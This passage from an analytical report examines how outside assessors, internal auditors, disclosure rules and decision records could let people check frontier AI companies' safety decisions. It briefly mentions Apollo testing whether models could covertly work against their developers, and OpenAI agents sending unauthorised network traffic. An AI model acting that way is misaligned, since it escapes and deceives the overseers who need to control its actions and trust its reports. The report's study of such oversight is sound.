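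OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reprints many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and mostly staff whom OpenAI has approved |
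| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

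Anthropic and OpenAI can both seek redactions to outside evaluators' reports, but on different terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

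Apollo's rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule could seriously hinder process tracing, because the best evidence of why managers delayed a model may be what one of them said in a meeting.

An earlier METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company may redact. It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),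 he argued that the removed details would have helped other companies go faster. That is a reasonable argument for hiding training methods but a poor one for hiding who objected to a release and when, since no rival could use that information to train a better model.

Some reports are less heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes.

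### Whether assessors can see decisions

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. An assessor can learn how much influence the findings have only by observing how the company makes decisions.

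METR's position at Anthropic seems to allow this, because it may publish on the company's practices. It has already questioned one of Anthropic's judgements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report.

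In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, with an appendix on the differences. METR expected Anthropic to make the revisions to the public report that the updated review anticipated. Readers would then be able to use the two dated reviews and two versions of the report to check which points changed and in what order, although these would be changes to a document and not necessarily to a model.

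OpenAI's assessors will have less access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

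Apollo will get records of interventions in training, so it will see some decisions. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The most promising plan is a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect releases. So far the two organisations have only said that they intend to do it.

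In the hypothetical delay, a team with the access METR had at Anthropic could probably read the staff objection and the managers' replies. It could not read privileged legal advice, so it would struggle to test whether the law caused the delay. It would also have a conflict of interest if its own finding was one of the possible causes. Someone other than the assessor should therefore judge how much assessors' findings matter.

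### Internal audit and disclosure

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board on whether its controls are effective. Most of the safety frameworks SaferAI rated do not provide for internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out three levels of audit.

| Level | What auditors check | How fast results go out of date | Cost |
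|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, reliability of filters | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, response to incidents | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, how concerns reach senior people, how managers override a rule | Slowly | Low |

Governance audits are the cheapest, delay releases the least and provide the most direct evidence about which interventions work. Auditors could pick ten releases and check whether each objection reached the person who was supposed to hear it. However, an annual audit would be too slow to influence most releases. The paper cites an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days, or about three a year.

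Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, so that different people can see different amounts of sensitive material. The arrangement still depends on the board, which receives the reports and may keep them private. The paper compares designs but does not test any at a company, so we do not know how well they would work at a frontier AI company.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, address models that do important work inside the company, such as writing training code. California's SB 53 already requires companies to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice requires a description of how a model has been used in developing other models. Neither specifies which facts to report.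 Charnock and colleagues propose questions on four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** how the models score on tests of AI research, and how they differ from public ones.
- **Usage:** how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** which safeguards apply, and whether anyone has tried to defeat them.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company prohibits, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour.

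Companies would publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. The answers would mostly describe practices, so they wouldn't identify which intervention caused a change. But regular figures would narrow the search by showing when a practice changed. If the share of training changes that experts review jumped from 20% to 60% in one quarter, a researcher would know to read that quarter's messages.

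### A record of each decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies write down the reasons for a decision before acting on it, in a record with five parts. Here is how that record might look for the original plan to release the model on 1 June.

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the evidence | The outside assessor, on 8 May |
| Who challenged the decision, and what they said | Four engineers, on 12 May, asked managers to wait for a new test |
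| Who decided | The chief executive, on 16 May, accepted the challenge |
| Whether anyone could still stop or undo it | Yes until release, but nobody could recall published weights |
| What happened afterwards | The model failed the new test in June and passed in July |

An independent supervisor would read everything, while the public would get a summary that names the person who decided. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential, so that junior staff could object without suffering for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want records of the decisions that lead up to a release. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A record from May might show whether anyone had argued for taking the traffic more seriously.

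They also want companies to publish how many decisions they recorded, how many were challenged, how many changed after a challenge and how many the company stopped. They consider the number that changed after a challenge the most informative. Suppose a company records 400 decisions in a year, staff and assessors challenge 60 of them, and 12 of those 60 (20%) change. Some of the 12 would have changed anyway, so the average challenge raises the chance of a change by at most 20 percentage points.

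This is a useful upper limit, but it misses part of the effect. Managers who expect a challenge, like those who expect a veto, may drop a plan before anyone records it. They can also inflate the count by proposing things they are happy to give up. Rosenbacke and colleagues also mention the danger that staff log a challenge after the decision, when it can no longer change anything. An auditor could catch this by comparing a random sample of records with the original messages.

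### Ninety minutes at a start-up

Some researchers have studied governance at a company where they work. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) describe a start-up where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. The company makes AI tools for industrial training and has about ten people in development and related roles. The study uses insider action research, in which a researcher tries to solve a problem at work and studies the attempt.

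Jarvers reduced the relevant parts of the EU AI Act to 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight colleagues at a start-up spent 90 minutes comparing the requirements with their current work, suggesting ways to meet them, and ranking the suggestions by impact and effort. The start-up's products were not in the Act's high-risk category, so it was preparing voluntarily.

The workshop led to planned actions for all 14 requirements, a 12-month plan and tasks in the team's ordinary project software. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed some of the work for eight weeks. The requirements fell into three overlapping groups:

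- **Staff already wanted it.** The Act's rule on logging matched the engineers' wish for a better way to trace faults that customers reported, so one new tool served both purposes.
- **The company already did it.** A check found that the product already told users when they were dealing with AI, and staff only had to document this.
- **Staff saw little point in it.** Developers called the value of detailed technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible".

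These groups make it harder to tell what the law or the workshop caused. The logging tool is the study's clearest success, but the team had already made such a tool a priority and might have installed it anyway. The law probably adds most where staff would otherwise do nothing, as with the documentation, but there they are also most likely to do the minimum. A survey that counted the tasks companies finished would not show the difference between these two cases.

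Attitudes improved, at least for a while. One participant began to see governance "less like a necessary evil". But seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product quality for time and resources. Developers did not become legal experts through the workshop, and the governance officer kept final responsibility for compliance. The workshop had no comparison group, and participants may have been polite to a colleague who had organised it and hoped it would succeed. An outside co-facilitator took separate notes, which only partly reduces that problem.

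The start-up builds on other companies' models, so its experience is weak evidence of whether a frontier AI company would delay a release. The study is useful because an observer saw a legal duty become a task and could see which duties staff took seriously.

### Who gets in, and for how long

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, a weakness that experts raise in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Companies that let outsiders in may also be more careful than those that don't, so findings about them may not apply to other companies. Within a company, if managers choose the training run, the period and the people to interview, even an excellent assessment could rest on an unrepresentative sample.

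The Indian Express also reports two restrictions that the companies and evaluators discussed in October. The first would have company employees watch the assessors at work, which could make staff less frank. METR has proposed private interviews instead. The second would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would make it harder to compare how two companies handled the same kind of warning.

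People may behave differently once they know that an outsider is reading their messages. Charnock and colleagues cite research from 2005 which found that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. This benefits safety and is part of what assessors achieve, but it complicates measurement because the assessor sees the company at its best. Managers might also move awkward discussions to the phone, or include a lawyer so that the messages become privileged. Records from before September 2026, when the companies promised this access, are less likely to be distorted in these ways because their writers had less reason to expect outside readers.

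Finally, a company can end the access. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that a bank does not pay its supervisor, that the supervisor can escalate from a question to an order through known steps, and that it can act as well as report. The first objection is weaker against METR, which, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and free use of their models. The other two objections still hold. An assessor that hopes for a second contract, or even just continued access, has a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did when plants could replace them.

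Short contracts make this worse and are poorly suited to process tracing. Assessors on a four-month contract may see a challenge but not the decision that follows it, or the reversal a year later. Companies could reduce the problem at little expense by depositing dated decision records with an independent body that keeps them after the assessors leave. Researchers could then study a delay once the model was obsolete and its secrets were much less valuable.
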